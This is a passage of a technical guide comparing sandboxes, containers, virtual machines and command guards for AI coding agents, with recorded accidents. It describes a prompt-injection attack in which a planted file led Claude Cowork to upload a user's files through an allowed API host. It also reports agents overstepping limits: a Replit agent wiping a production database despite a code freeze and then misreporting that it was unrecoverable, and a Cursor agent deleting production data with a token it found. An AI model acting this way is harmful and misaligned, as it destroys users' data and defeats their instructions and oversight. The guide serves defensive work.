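A few things still cross the virtual machine's boundary. Local MCP servers run on the host, and any container they start uses the host's Docker. Agents can also share a folder of skills (reusable instructions and scripts), which is read-only by default. If a developer makes it writable for one sandbox, an agent there can change the skills that agents in other sandboxes load. Programs inside a sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting if untrusted code has run.

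A malicious package installed in a sandbox will still be there after the sandbox is stopped and restarted. Removing the sandbox deletes the microVM and everything stored in it, including the package.

### Editing the project or a clone of it

By default, `sbx run` mounts the current directory with write access, which Docker calls a direct mount. The agent therefore changes the real project, and deleting the sandbox doesn't undo those changes. Docker's promise that a developer can delete a misbehaving agent's sandbox with "nothing to roll back on your host" isn't true of a direct mount.

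With the `--clone` option, the agent works on a private clone of the repository inside the microVM, much as in Winninger's setup. Docker mounts the original repository read-only, so the agent can't change its source files, history or hooks through this mount.

The agent can still read the repository's files, though. The read-only mount covers the entire repository, including files that Git ignores, such as an `.env` file containing passwords. Docker recommends keeping such files outside the project. Another option is to create a sandbox without mounting a workspace.

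| | Direct mount | Clone | No workspace mount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can delete the host's project files | Yes | No | No |
| Agent can change the host's Git hooks | Yes | No | No |
| Agent can read the project's `.env` file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes reach the host | At once | When the developer fetches commits | Only if someone moves them out |
| Removing the sandbox deletes the agent's work | No | Yes, unless fetched | Yes |

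A direct mount, like a container's writable mount, lets the agent change build files, editor tasks and Git hooks that later run on the host. Docker's blog post *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes this risk. The contributor who wrote it had let Claude Code rebuild a blog of 146 posts without a sandbox. They had checked page scores and build results but not each changed file, and had never opened the directory that holds Git hooks. Changes to hooks don't appear in `git diff`, so the developer has to check them separately.

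### Keys that stay on the host

Docker Sandboxes keeps API keys on the host and gives the agent a placeholder, much as Claude Code's credential masking does. Docker's *Architecture* explains that a proxy on the host adds the real key only after checking the request's destination against the network policy.

According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, when a developer signs in to Claude from inside a Docker sandbox, the session token stays on the host, whereas Anthropic's example dev container keeps the login inside the container.

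This protection comes from Docker's proxy, and other virtual machines may lack it. ccvm, a small open-source tool, runs Claude Code in a virtual machine. According to its *Threat model & scope*, the agent can read the login token it receives, and the default network settings would let it send the token and the whole project anywhere. ccvm has an optional list of allowed hosts, but it enforces the list inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root access could remove it. ccvm therefore removes the agent's `sudo` access when the developer turns the list on. Docker's proxy runs outside the virtual machine, so Docker can leave `sudo` on.

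### A boundary for people who don't read shell commands

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that it launched in January 2026. The user picks a folder, and Claude reads and edits the files in it. Anthropic reasons that developers can usually judge a shell command, but office workers shouldn't be expected to recognise one that searches a folder and deletes every match. Approval prompts give office workers little protection, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's judgement.

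The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine. It mounted the chosen folder and Claude's own `.claude` folder, and the agent could see nothing else on the host. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, while the virtual machine received a token with narrower permissions for that session. Unlike Claude Code, this version had no process outside the boundary that could grant a command an exception.

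Cowork could still damage the folder itself. InfoQ (2026) cites unconfirmed user reports on GitHub and Reddit that Cowork accidentally "consumed" 11 GB of files, apparently meaning it deleted them. A working virtual machine would not prevent such a loss in a writable folder. Cowork can also mount folders as read-only, or as writable with deletion blocked. Blocking deletion helps, but an agent could presumably still ruin a document by overwriting it.

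### Why the agent moved out

Running everything in the virtual machine made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't run either, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the cycle of model queries and tool calls, to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, tended to break when it was updated, and sometimes had to work with programs on the host.

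Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines any code Claude runs. That is fair for shell commands, but file tools and web fetches now run on the host too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. The app's own permission checks limit them to connected folders and allowed hosts, so a flaw in those checks could expose files that the original design kept out of reach. Cowork now resembles Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which also confines commands but not file tools.

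Cowork handles a failed start more safely than Claude Code does. If Cowork's virtual machine isn't available, shell commands return an error, while Claude Code by default runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

Most people starting a Cowork task today no longer use the local virtual machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that new tasks on its individual plans have run on the company's servers since 6 October 2026. Claude can still read and write the folders a user has connected through the desktop app, so those files still need backups.

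### How files left through an approved destination

Two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal a user's files without breaking out of the virtual machine. Cowork let code connect only to a short list of hosts. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list existed partly to stop this kind of theft. Anthropic's own API, which programs use to reach Claude, had to be on the list because Cowork couldn't work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads.

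The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic concedes that the sandbox worked perfectly but did not stop the data from getting out.

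The weakness existed before Cowork. The Decoder reports that, according to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already disclosed it in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem without fixing it.

Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects those that use a key from a file. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the sender's behalf. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

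Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of safe destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows everything people can do there. If a developer allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries, the agent may also be able to publish the developer's files there. Docker's *Policies* gives a similar warning about `github.com`, and Docker acknowledges that its default rules include wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many unrelated services.

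Anthropic's fix works because Anthropic runs the service and can recognise its own token, so few developers could copy it for every host on their list. The Cambridge guidance suggests starting with Docker's Balanced policy and allowing more hosts for each project as needed. That is sensible for ordinary work, but Balanced already allows code hosts. For files that must not leak, it would be safer to start with Locked Down, which blocks every host until the developer allows it, and to leave out any file the agent doesn't need.

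### What security software on the host can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the virtual machine appeared to this software as a single process. The software couldn't inspect anything inside because the isolation that kept Claude away from the host also blocked monitoring from the host.

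Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that Cowork activity now also appears in the Compliance API, a service for retrieving such records. Tasks remain invisible to security software on the employee's computer even when they are moved to the cloud.

Docker Sandboxes probably creates the same blind spot. Its `sbx policy log` command lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted, which would help a developer notice an unfamiliar server. But such a list would not have revealed the Cowork leak, because the stolen files went to a host that Cowork routinely contacted.

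### Flaws around the hypervisor

Looking back over its products, Anthropic found that the hypervisors and other well-tested components had held up, while software it had written around them had failed. Docker Sandboxes had similar trouble in 2026. Four published flaws were in the software around the hypervisor:

- In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) recorded gaps in the network controls, each of which failed to cover one kind of traffic.
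- In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) described a host directory that remained writable from inside the sandbox after the developer had attached it as read-only.
- In November, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* listed a flaw in how the product ran Git on the host. It obeyed settings in the repository that an agent with a direct mount could have edited, and those settings could start a program outside the microVM.

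The November flaw could affect even developers who had switched to clone mode, if an earlier direct-mount session had changed the repository's settings. Docker fixed it in version 0.50.0. Developers who rely on these boundaries need to update the sandbox software as promptly as they update the operating system.

### Five sandboxes compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five AI sandbox products in May 2026, installing them on one Linux server with default settings. They considered a single operator running untrusted code on their own machine. Three of the products use microVMs, one is gVisor, and one, Daytona, uses ordinary containers.

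The comparison used six measures. Two came from probes inside each sandbox, which counted the risky kernel features a program could reach and the details it could learn about the host. A third was whether an operator could add Linux protections. The other three covered the engine, the software that isolates the program: its published flaws over two years, how quickly fixes reached the product, and whether its developers publicly fuzz it (feed it large amounts of unusual input to find bugs).

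| Product | Type | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 | Published flaws that might allow escape | Engine updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 1 | None for 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 | None for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | No flaws published | Every 1–3 months |
| gVisor | Second kernel in an ordinary program | 5 | 2 | 0 | Continuous |
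| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 | Arrive with Docker's |

The counts of reachable features are easy to misread because they don't distinguish the guest kernel from the host's. microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but a program in microsandbox mostly reaches the guest kernel, while one in Daytona reaches the host kernel. The revealed details are facts such as the processor model and disk serial numbers, which could help an attacker identify the machine. They don't include the developer's files.

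Daytona's results are also weak evidence about carefully configured containers, because Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode. An operator can't add five of the extra protections without changing Daytona's code, and privileged mode is the reason for four of those five.

The most useful result for someone choosing a product is that some products lack security fixes that have already been released. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc, the program that starts Daytona's containers, almost always released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw. But arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including one that fixed a critical flaw that could leak data from the host. That fix had been available for at least 90 days. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but was up to date. A separate kernel provides less protection if the software that isolates it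 is more than a year old, so developers should check when a product last updated its engine.

microsandbox has no published escapes, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't count that in its favour. They found no published flaws of any kind in its engine, no public fuzzing and no academic study of it, so the clean record may only mean that few people have looked. The study did not include Docker Sandboxes. Docker's monitor is new too, and similar caution seems reasonable until outsiders have tested it more.

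Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank the products overall, because operators care about different things. Only gVisor met their escape-resistance standard without caveats, and no product met all their standards, which also covered leaked host details, extra protections and updates. They didn't try to break out of any product, so the results describe exposure and past flaws, not how often an attack would succeed. The results still give developers little reason to assume that any microVM is safer than gVisor.

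### Remote systems

A virtual machine, like a container, does not stop a remote server from carrying out a valid request. If an agent in a Docker sandbox mistakenly sends a request to delete a production database, the proxy adds the real key and the cloud provider deletes the database.

By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs requests with them. The keys never enter the microVM, but any process inside can use the SSH agent to authenticate. If the network policy allows the connection, a malicious package could log in to a server as the developer while the sandbox is running. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, SSH connections need an explicit rule, so it makes sense to allow only the servers the task requires, or to turn off forwarding.

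The damage an agent can do to a remote system therefore depends on its credential's permissions. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change production data. If the agent needs write access, a command guard inside the virtual machine is still useful because it can stop a recognisable force push, which the hypervisor would treat as ordinary network traffic.

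## What does each protection cost to set up and run on macOS and Linux?

Most of these protections are free to download. They mainly take up developers' time, first during installation and later whenever an ordinary command fails or runs slowly.

| | Command guard | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install on macOS | The guard, plus a hook for each agent | Nothing | Docker or a similar program | Docker Sandboxes or a similar program |
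| Install on Linux | The same | For Claude Code, two packages; on recent Ubuntu, also a security profile | Docker Engine or Podman | The same, with hardware virtualisation turned on |
| Setup effort, as Anthropic rates it | | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux | Medium, or up to high for a custom image | High |
| When it causes delay | Every command | Every sandboxed command | At the start; on a Mac, also with shared files | At the start and with shared files |
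| Published delay | dcg: target under 0.1 ms to match patterns, limit 200 ms | | | |
| Memory | Only during a check | Little beyond the command's own | The agent and its tools; on a Mac, also a Linux virtual machine | A second operating system, the agent and its tools |
| Upkeep | Testing the hook, removing old exceptions | Lists of hosts and directories, exceptions | Image, agent version, firewall list | Virtual machine software, guest packages, network policy |

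The effort ratings come from Anthropic, which gives no setup times. Its "high" rating for virtual machines seems right for someone who builds one by hand. Docker Sandboxes is also in the virtual machine category, but it is a single free product that doesn't need Docker Desktop, so it is probably no harder to set up than a dev container.

The row for published delays is mostly empty because there are few measurements from a named machine. Even dcg's figures are design targets and sample traces, with no hardware given. Developers can get a more useful number by timing their own project's installation and tests with and without the protection.

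### Installing a guard

The same guard usually runs on both macOS and Linux. *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* has ready-made programs for Intel and ARM processors on both systems. The quickest way to install it is a single command that downloads and runs a script. The script selects the right program, verifies its checksum and adds hooks to the supported agents. Users can also download the script and read it before running it. The `--no-configure` option installs dcg without changing any agent's settings.

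Claude Code needs a restart before it uses the new hook. The command `dcg test "rm -rf ./build"` shows whether dcg would block that deletion, without deleting anything. This tests only dcg's rules, so it is also worth testing the hook by asking the agent to run a command that dcg should block, in a project whose files are disposable.

`dcg setup` can add the startup check for a missing hook. The check needs a small program called `jq`. If `jq` isn't installed, the check silently doesn't run, so the hook may be missing even if no warning appears.

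Some guards are less portable. *omamori*, which intercepts destructive commands and substitutes safer ones, supports only macOS.

dcg's delay hardly matters. If an agent runs 300 commands in a session, pattern matching at the target speed adds about 0.03 seconds in total. If every check ran up to the 200-millisecond limit, the total would be a minute. Both figures leave out the time to start dcg. Developers will probably lose more time to commands that dcg blocks unnecessarily. They can add exceptions for those and give each one an expiry date, and `dcg allowlist prune` removes the expired ones.

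### Which agents offer a hook

A guard also needs an agent that calls it before running a command. dcg's list of agents is a good starting point, but parts of it were out of date by late 2026.

| Agent | Hook before a shell command | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | |
| Codex | Yes | Developer must approve the hook; coverage was incomplete in May 2026 |
| Copilot | Yes | dcg needs installing in each repository |
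| Cursor | Yes | dcg adds a small Python script to connect the two |
| Hermes, Grok | Yes | Grok asks the developer to trust hooks stored in a project |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Closed to most individual accounts since June 2026 |
| Antigravity | In the command-line version | Apparently not in the editor or desktop app; not on dcg's list |
| OpenCode | Through a plugin | dcg's installer doesn't set it up |
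| Continue | In the command-line version, since March 2026 | dcg's installer doesn't set it up |
| Aider | No | Offers only Git's hooks |
| Auggie, Mistral Vibe | Yes | Not on dcg's list |

Claude Code is the simplest case. Anthropic says it triggers the same hooks in the terminal, in editor extensions and in its desktop app.

Copilot's hooks work in its command-line agent and its cloud agent, according to GitHub. Visual Studio Code and the Copilot app use the same hook format as the command-line agent, according to the editor's documentation. But if a developer picks Claude or Codex for a session in that editor, the session uses that agent's own hooks, so a guard set up only for Copilot would not check anything in that session.

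dcg's installer adds the hook to Codex's settings, but the developer must then review and trust it through the `/hooks` command. Codex skips any new or changed hook until this is done, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. In the meantime, it prints a warning at startup and runs commands without the guard.

In May 2026, even an approved Codex hook couldn't check every command. Codex passed only simple shell calls to hooks, and hooks only partly covered its newer way of running commands. If a hook replied that a person should decide, Codex reported an error and let the command run. A guard that asks for confirmation in Claude Code therefore has to refuse the command outright in Codex.

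Google has replaced Gemini CLI, one of the agents on dcg's list, with Antigravity. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop working on 18 June for free users and subscribers to Google's consumer AI plans. Companies with the right licence and people with a paid API key can still use it. Antigravity's command-line version keeps hooks, but its features don't all match Gemini CLI's, so a guard written for Gemini CLI may need changes.

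Antigravity's editor and desktop app may ignore hooks altogether. In *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, posted on Google's forum in August 2026, Ryujin asked why a hook that should have blocked an npm package never ran in the editor. Another user replied that they had registered one hook in every documented way on a Mac and tried it in all three versions of Antigravity. The command-line version called the hook before every tool call, while the editor and the desktop app never called it and showed no error. This was one person's test of particular releases, and a July blog post seems to show a hook working in the editor, but developers should test a guard in either app before relying on it.

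dcg lists Continue as an agent without a hook, but its developers have since added a hook system compatible with Claude Code's to the command-line version. Aider has changed less. The latest release on the page for Aider's *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal* in September 2026 was still 0.86.2, so dcg's description of it probably still holds.

Some other agents with hooks aren't on dcg's list, including Mistral's Vibe and Augment Code's Auggie. Mistral's documentation uses a guard against dangerous shell commands as its example hook. Augment Code warns that a command still runs if the hook crashes or times out. The developer has to connect dcg to either agent by hand and check that the agent handles dcg's replies correctly.

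### Turning on a sandbox

On macOS, a developer can type `/sandbox` in Claude Code and start immediately because Seatbelt comes with the system. Apple has deprecated the command-line tool `sandbox-exec` and could remove it, in which case the agents' makers would quickly need a replacement. Until then, the practical upkeep is a short test after each major macOS update.

For that test, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory, which should fail. The developer should decline any offer to retry the command outside the sandbox. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt isn't a valid test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

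On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages. One is bubblewrap, and the other is socat, which carries network traffic to the proxy. On Ubuntu or Debian, this command installs both:

```bash
sudo apt install bubblewrap socat
```

Claude Code checks for them only when it starts, so it needs a restart to detect them. An optional third component, the seccomp filter, blocks Unix sockets. Without it, sandboxed commands may be able to send requests to programs outside the sandbox.

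Ubuntu 24.04 and later need one more change. Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which give an ordinary user some administrator-like powers inside an isolated view of the system. These powers also expose parts of the kernel that attackers have exploited before, so Ubuntu uses AppArmor, a security system that limits individual programs, to restrict them. Bubblewrap then can't build the sandbox. This command shows whether the restriction is on:

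```bash
sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns
```

If the answer is 1, the developer has to add an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces, then reload AppArmor. If the answer is 0, or an error that the setting doesn't exist, the developer doesn't have to do anything. The profile is a better fix than turning off the restriction for the whole machine, which would also let every other program create user namespaces.

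The AppArmor step is easy to miss because Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox when a required package is missing. Developers on Linux should therefore turn on `failIfUnavailable` and run the home-directory test.

Putting the whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime takes more work, because the developer has to write a settings file first. The file has to make the project, Claude Code's configuration and a temporary directory writable. On a Mac, the temporary directory must be listed as `/private/tmp`, because `/tmp` is a link to it. On Linux, the runtime ignores permission to write to a path that doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to create Claude Code's configuration files before the first start. The Linux version also needs the search program ripgrep.

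Linux protection also needs more attention after a session, because the runtime lists the files to protect at launch and misses any created later. Anthropic advises checking such files after unattended work. On macOS, the runtime's built-in write restrictions also cover a repository that the agent creates while it works.

On Windows, Claude Code and Cursor can sandbox commands only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux alongside Windows.

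### What a sandbox slows down

Haugland gives no timings for Cursor's sandbox but says the slowest step on Linux is finding the files the developer has told Cursor to ignore and replacing each with a locked copy. The macOS version doesn't need this step. A delay is therefore most likely to be noticeable in a large Linux project with many ignored files.

An agent that retries blocked commands can waste more time than the sandbox itself adds. In Cursor's early tests, the agent often did this instead of asking for the access it needed. Agents recovered much better after Cursor's developers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. Claude Code similarly names the blocked host when a network connection fails. If an agent still keeps repeating a command, the developer can save time by describing the restriction in the project's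 instructions.

### What stops working

Some common tools fail in Claude Code's sandbox, and the failures differ between the two systems:

| Task | macOS | Linux | Fix, and the access it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git over SSH | Fails | Works once the host is allowed | Switch to HTTPS, which needs a token. Excluding Git's network commands lets them reach any host |
| Connecting to a server already running on the machine | Fails | Fails | On macOS, a setting opens every local port. On Linux, exclude the command, which gives it full access |
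| Docker | Fails | Fails | Exclude specific Docker commands, which then have full access |
| Database client | Usually fails | Usually fails | Exclude one script that uses it, which then has full access |
| Certificate checks in `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` | May fail | No known problem | Exclude the tool, which then has full access and its stored logins |
| Signing in through a browser | Fails | No known problem | A setting allows it, but also lets commands start programs outside the sandbox |
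| Jest tests | May hang | May hang | Add `--no-watchman`; gives up nothing |
| Copying to the clipboard | May fail | May fail | Use Claude Code's `/copy`; gives up nothing |

Excluding a tool often removes far more protection than the task requires. For example, excluding `gh` to fix a certificate error also lets the agent use GitHub with the developer's saved login and no network limits. A narrower change, such as adding one writable directory or allowed host, is worth trying first. Permission rules still apply to an excluded tool, so a rule that requires approval before each use restores some control.

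Claude Code applies exclusions only when every command on the line that the agent sends matches one. If the developer has excluded `docker compose *`, the line `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox and the Docker part fails. Excluding `npm ci` too would fix the error but would also run every package's install script with full access. A safer solution is to tell the agent to run Docker commands on a separate line. A build target that calls Docker doesn't match the exclusion, because the Docker command isn't in the line that the agent sends.

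Access to local servers from inside a sandbox can depend heavily on the operating system. Suppose a project's tests use a database that runs in a Docker container on the developer's machine. On a Mac, turning on `allowLocalBinding` lets the sandboxed tests reach the database, but also every other service on the machine's local ports. The tests could then use a service that requires no password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox.

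On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private set of local ports, and `allowLocalBinding` has no effect. The usual fix is to exclude the test command, but that takes the whole test suite out of the sandbox, including the third-party packages it loads. If the tests can start their own temporary database, they can stay in the sandbox, because a command can reach servers it started itself. Otherwise, a container or virtual machine that holds both the agent and the database may be less trouble.

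On Linux, Claude Code protects missing settings files by putting empty files in their place. If a session is killed while a command is running, these empty files stay behind and Claude Code can't save settings there. `claude doctor` finds the leftover files, and the developer can delete them when no other session is using the project.

### Why containers cost more on a Mac

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS doesn't have, so Docker Desktop and similar programs start a Linux virtual machine on the Mac and run the containers inside it. The virtual machine adds a boundary between the containers and the Mac's kernel, but it takes up memory and has to start before any container can.

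The container's virtual machine also slows access to shared files. A mounted workspace stays on the Mac's disk, so when a program in the container opens one of its files, the request has to go from the virtual machine to macOS and back. The delay is hardly noticeable with a few large files, but a JavaScript project can have tens of thousands of small ones in `node_modules`, so installing packages or running tests may take noticeably longer than on the Mac itself.

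The usual remedy is to keep `node_modules` in storage inside the virtual machine and share only the source code. The editor on the Mac then can't read the installed packages unless it connects to the container, as with a dev container. Separate copies also prevent conflicts between operating systems. Some packages include compiled parts that work on only one system, so if the container and the Mac share one `node_modules`, installing packages in one can break the other.

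Docker Sandboxes' clone mode should avoid much of the slowdown because the agent works on files inside the microVM, so this safer option may also be faster on a Mac.

On Linux, containers use the host's kernel and reach mounted files directly, so neither overhead arises. File ownership is a common nuisance, though. If a container runs as root, files it creates in the workspace may also belong to root on the host, and the developer then needs administrator rights to change them. Running the container under an ordinary user account usually solves this. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code also won't start as root if it is set to skip permission prompts.

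### Choosing software for each system

Docker Desktop is the most familiar way to run containers on a Mac, but larger companies have to pay for it. Podman and Colima are free alternatives that also use a Linux virtual machine.

In 2025, Apple introduced `container`, an open-source tool designed for Macs with Apple processors running macOS 26 or later. It runs standard Linux images but gives each container its own small virtual machine, whereas Docker Desktop puts many containers in one. A kernel flaw in one container therefore shouldn't expose the others. The tool doesn't replace Docker's background service, so developers who rely on dev containers or `docker compose` should check that their editor and scripts work with it before switching.

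On Linux, Docker Engine and Podman run containers without a virtual machine, and developers can add gVisor for a stronger boundary. Local virtual machines normally use KVM, the kernel's built-in support for virtualisation. KVM needs a processor feature that is sometimes turned off in the computer's firmware settings. The feature may be unavailable on a rented cloud server, because the server is often a virtual machine itself. Lima is a free program that creates Linux virtual machines on macOS and Linux, so it may suit a team that uses both.

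Virtual machines on Macs with Apple's processors run programs built for ARM, so an image available only for Intel has to run through translation, which is slower and sometimes fails. It makes sense to look for an ARM version of each image before moving a project.

A container or virtual machine also needs regular maintenance. The developer has to rebuild the image to get security fixes, update the agent if the image pins its version, and revise the network list as the project's dependencies change. Anthropic's cloud sessions need no local setup, and Anthropic handles the maintenance. They require a Claude subscription and usually a GitHub account, and the project has to leave the developer's machine.

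### Xcode and graphics cards

Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps, runs only on macOS. A Linux container can't run it, even on a Mac, because the container's kernel runs only Linux programs. An agent in the container can still edit the source code, but it can't build the app or test it in Apple's simulator.

The easiest protection for such a project is a Seatbelt sandbox with a command guard. Some builds will need adjusting because Swift's package manager uses Seatbelt to confine parts of its own work, and macOS generally doesn't let a sandboxed program start a second sandbox. The developer can turn off the package manager's sandbox with `--disable-sandbox` and rely on the agent's sandbox instead.

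For stronger isolation, the developer can run macOS itself in a virtual machine and install Xcode there. This takes tens of gigabytes of disk space and a lot of memory. Apple's licence also limits each Mac to two such virtual machines at a time, which restricts developers who want to run several agents in parallel.

Graphics processors create a similar problem for machine-learning projects. On a Mac, programs use the graphics processor through Metal, Apple's interface, which Linux containers don't have. Some container programs offer partial access by other means, but software written for Metal has to run on macOS. A Seatbelt sandbox may also restrict access to the graphics processor, so a short test is sensible before a long job.

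On Linux, containers can use an NVIDIA graphics card once the developer has installed NVIDIA's driver and Container Toolkit on the host. Programs in the container then send requests to the host's driver, which gives an attacker more code to target. A virtual machine can instead take over a whole card, but the host can't use that card at the same time. This works on a desktop computer with two cards but usually not on a laptop with one.

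## Which recorded accidents would each protection have stopped?

Past accidents make it easier to judge whether a protection is worth using. Nobody has rerun the following cases from 2025 and 2026 with the protections switched on, so the judgments about what each protection would have stopped are inferences from product documentation.

The verdicts assume four ordinary setups. The command guard is dcg with its default packs. The operating-system sandbox is Claude Code's, turned on with its default limits. The container is Anthropic's example dev container, and the virtual machine is Docker Sandboxes with its default direct mount. For accidents that happened on Windows or in a cloud service, the verdicts cover what the same mistake would have done on a Mac or Linux machine.

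### Work lost inside the project

Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* reports that a Claude Code user lost four hours of uncommitted code to a single `git reset --hard` around January 2026. Another user lost three days of work even though CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, had forbidden the action. Yurukusa builds hooks that block such commands and so has a reason to stress the danger, but a hard reset can erase uncommitted code.

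dcg would have blocked that reset. Claude Code's sandbox would have allowed it, because most of `.git` stays writable, while the sandboxes in Codex and Zed should have made it fail. The container and the virtual machine both share the real project with the agent, so the reset would have discarded the same code. Docker's clone mode would have protected uncommitted code in the developer's own copy, but not code that the agent had written in the clone and not yet committed.

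A script caused a much larger loss in September 2026. A developer who analysed stock-options data on Windows asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one had to rebuild a test copy of the project. This copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

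The agent wrote a cleanup script because the project's own script couldn't refresh the test copy, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The cleanup script's safeguard for linked folders didn't cover the folders nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project. It also deleted Git's stored history, and the developer had no remote copy. Both articles rely on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

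dcg would probably have missed this deletion because it happened inside a script file, though it might have caught the same code written directly into a command.

Whether the other protections would have helped depends on where the live files were. On macOS and Linux, a link doesn't widen a sandbox's limits, because the kernel applies them to the file's real location. In a container or virtual machine, a link can't reach a directory that the developer hasn't mounted. But if the workspace held both the live files and the test copy, a sandbox, container or virtual machine would have allowed the deletion. Mounting the originals read-only would have enforced the developer's instruction to leave them alone and still let the agent copy from them.

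Sometimes the files at risk are the ones the agent has to edit. In November 2026, a law professor at the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox. A boundary could have protected the syllabus but not the notes, which Claude needed to edit, so the Dropbox copy mattered more.

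### A deleted home directory

On 8 December 2025, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. They had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository, according to Docker. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which Claude itself later picked out of the log:

```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are project directories, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese review of such accidents, says that the lost data included the keychain, where macOS keeps passwords, and that the user could not recover it.

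dcg would have blocked this command. It would also have blocked the command without `~/`, though, so a developer who often overrides dcg for routine cleanups might have overridden it here too. CC Safety Net allows `rm -rf` inside the project by default, so a refusal from it would have been a clearer warning.

Under Claude Code's sandbox, the kernel would have blocked `rm` from deleting most of the home directory. But `rm` continues after a deletion fails, so if the repository was somewhere in the home directory, as most people's projects are, `rm` would have reached it and deleted nearly everything in it. The user would have lost one old repository but kept their other files.

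In a container or virtual machine, the command would have deleted only that environment's home directory. The rest of the project would also have survived, unless the developer had mounted it inside that directory.

Google's Antigravity caused a similar loss on Windows in late 2025. A user named Tassos, who knew only a little web programming, wanted an app to sort photographs. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted his whole D: drive while clearing the project's cache, and he recovered little of the data. Google said it was investigating.

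Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. Even if it had asked for approval, Tassos might not have spotted the wrong path, but limiting its access to the project folder would have saved the rest of the drive.

### Production databases

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent runs in the cloud. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to @IT, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to make changes, and it decided that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix. The agent then told him that the data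 couldn't be restored, but he restored it himself.

dcg's default packs would probably have let the agent's command through. A database pack might have caught it if the text of the command showed the deletion.

Isolation wouldn't have helped either, because the agent already ran on Replit's servers, away from Lemkin's computer, and could reach the database from there. A network limit could have blocked the connection, but the agent presumably needed that database for its ordinary work, since Replit didn't automatically separate development databases from production ones until after the accident. An agent that can open only a development database can't harm customers' data, even if it ignores a code freeze.

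On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the company's founder, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the live system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request.

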